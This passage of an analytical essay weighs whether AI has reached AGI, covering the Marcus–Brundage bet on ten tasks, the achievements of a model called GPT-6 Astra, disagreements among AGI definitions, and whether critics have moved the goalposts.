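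If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needed about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, provided that doing so would take modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This avoids a weakness of the Metaculus questions, which may stay unresolved for years until someone runs a test. A system can be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

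The judges had announced no rulings by December 2026, so none of the ten tasks was officially complete. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. That now looks too harsh for at least some tasks.

There is a strong case that AI has met the bet's video game condition. Astra has learned unfamiliar puzzle games, won NetHack and finished level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge, though the bet requires "almost any" new game. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution five days after Marcus wrote. There is a good argument that the solution is of Nobel calibre, although mathematics has no Nobel Prize and a strict judge might not call a theorem a scientific discovery.

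AI systems are probably close to converting proofs too. In April, the best system scored only 17% on ArXivLean, a benchmark of formal mathematics (The Aggregate Digest, *AI Benchmark Digest*, 2026), but by September Astra had formalised the Navier–Stokes proof. The bet requires success on all 20 test papers. A system that converts 97% of such papers would do that only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

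Current models can do the film, novel, obituary, brief and coding tasks at least some of the time. Words such as "reliably" and "bug-free" make the tasks harder to pass, because an AI could fail a task it otherwise did well over a single invented fact or programming error. The case is weakest for the books and screenplays, since judges would have to compare them with prize-winning work and couldn't use a score to decide.

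Brundage would lose the bet if an AI could do only the six tasks on the list that are expected of ordinary adults and experts. The AI must also do at least two of the four hardest tasks. Those two could be the mathematics and science tasks, so Brundage could win without an AI writing anything worth a literary prize.

### What the standards disagree about

Astra does well by some of these standards and badly by others mainly because they measure different things, such as breadth or peak ability. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics under the ten-ability definition, so the model that solved Navier–Stokes would score no higher in mathematics, and it would fail the test overall if its memory were as poor as GPT-5's. A standard based on peak ability would rate the same model above almost every mathematician. Breadth fits the word "general" better, but exceptional ability in one area, such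 as designing weapons or better AI, can matter more to the world.

Standards also differ in which humans they compare AI with. Chen and colleagues would probably count an AI as generally intelligent if it wrote obituaries as well as the average reporter, drafted ordinary contracts and taught school physics, but those abilities wouldn't help it with the Pulitzer task. No individual could meet a standard based on the best person at every task. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, argues for comparing AI with skilled people, because employers don't fill jobs with people chosen at random. He describes a Google DeepMind scale on which "competent" AGI has to beat the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In 2025, DeepMind's researchers thought AI had reached only the level below, "emerging" AGI.

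Chen and colleagues argue that the speed of learning doesn't matter, because a chess player who takes ten years to become a master is as good as one who takes a year. By that reasoning, a program that needs a million times as much practice as a person to play equally well is equally capable, but it would fail ARC Prize's definition, which requires learning as efficiently as a person does. Their argument seems right for a fixed skill such as chess, but a worker who needs a million examples of each change is not much use in a job where the software, customers and rules keep changing.

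Kapoor and Narayanan give a good example of how tools can affect whether a system meets a standard. Language models on their own are at best mediocre at chess, but a model that can download and run a chess program will beat any human. That model would pass a standard that only requires winning, but fail one that tests its own reasoning. It makes sense to ask whether the tool supplies the ability being tested. A chess program does, whereas the software that preserves Astra's reasoning contributes only what Astra has already worked out. It is therefore more reasonable to credit Astra with the 99.9% than to credit a model with a downloaded program's victory.

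Finally, people disagree about whether economic effects should count. Suppose an AI could design and run clinical trials better than any medical researcher, but the law didn't let it experiment on people. It would pass a test of ability but fail a test that required it to outperform researchers at their actual job. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite small economic effects as evidence against AGI, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Chen and colleagues reply that profit and efficiency are possible results of intelligence, not part of what it is. The economic evidence is relevant, since a system that could replace most office workers would be easy to sell. But it is weaker in the first years after a new ability appears, when few firms have had time to adopt it.

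Economic success can come without much general ability. Jensen Huang based a claim that AGI had arrived on the idea of an agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. But according to R&D World, he conceded that 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia.

### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

When AI passes a test, critics often say the test didn't show general intelligence and propose a harder one. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes Marcus for this. Marcus helped write the ten-ability definition but answered Huang by citing the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

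The bet came almost a year before the definition, so the dates don't support the claim that Marcus moved from an easier standard to a harder one. Forrester's better point is that the two standards differ, so someone who has signed both can cite whichever one the latest model fails. Marcus and his co-authors, in turn, accuse people who say AGI is here of lowering the standard.

Early standards were demanding. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Critics who ask for a wide range of everyday abilities today are applying a similar standard.

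The critics' best reply is that a pass can reveal a fault in the test, as happened with the Winograd schemas. But critics could use the same reply to dismiss any pass, and a simple calculation shows how much weight it deserves. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is AGI, and that any AGI would have a 95% chance of passing a certain test. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that the test is poor. A model that isn't AGI would have a 50% chance of passing a poor test and a 1% chance of passing a good one.

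The model passes. She is right to suspect the test, and should now put the chance that it is poor at about 70%. But she should also raise the chance that the model is AGI from 5% to about 32%. If she blames the test and stays at 5%, she has moved the goalposts, at least by her own numbers. So has someone who does this after each of several tests they had called good.

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues first that frontier models do badly on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, which it describes as a deliberately low bar that people clear easily. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Clearing a low bar doesn't prove that AI is AGI, so the author could consistently keep the conclusion, but should be less confident in it because the main evidence no longer holds.

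A critic can also choose a standard that is almost impossible for AI to pass. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right. But people can always search for one more such failure, and humans also fail at things that are trivial for machines, so if any odd failure disqualified a system, none would ever qualify as AGI. The failures that count, such as being unable to remember last week's instructions, are those that would stop a person from doing something important.

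Replacing a benchmark is easier to defend when its makers said beforehand what a pass would mean. ARC Prize presents its benchmarks as measures of the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and it expects to replace each one as AI improves. Marcus and Brundage set their ten tasks three years before the deadline. They have since openly amended the wording of two, but the change to the mathematics task made it easier for AI to pass.
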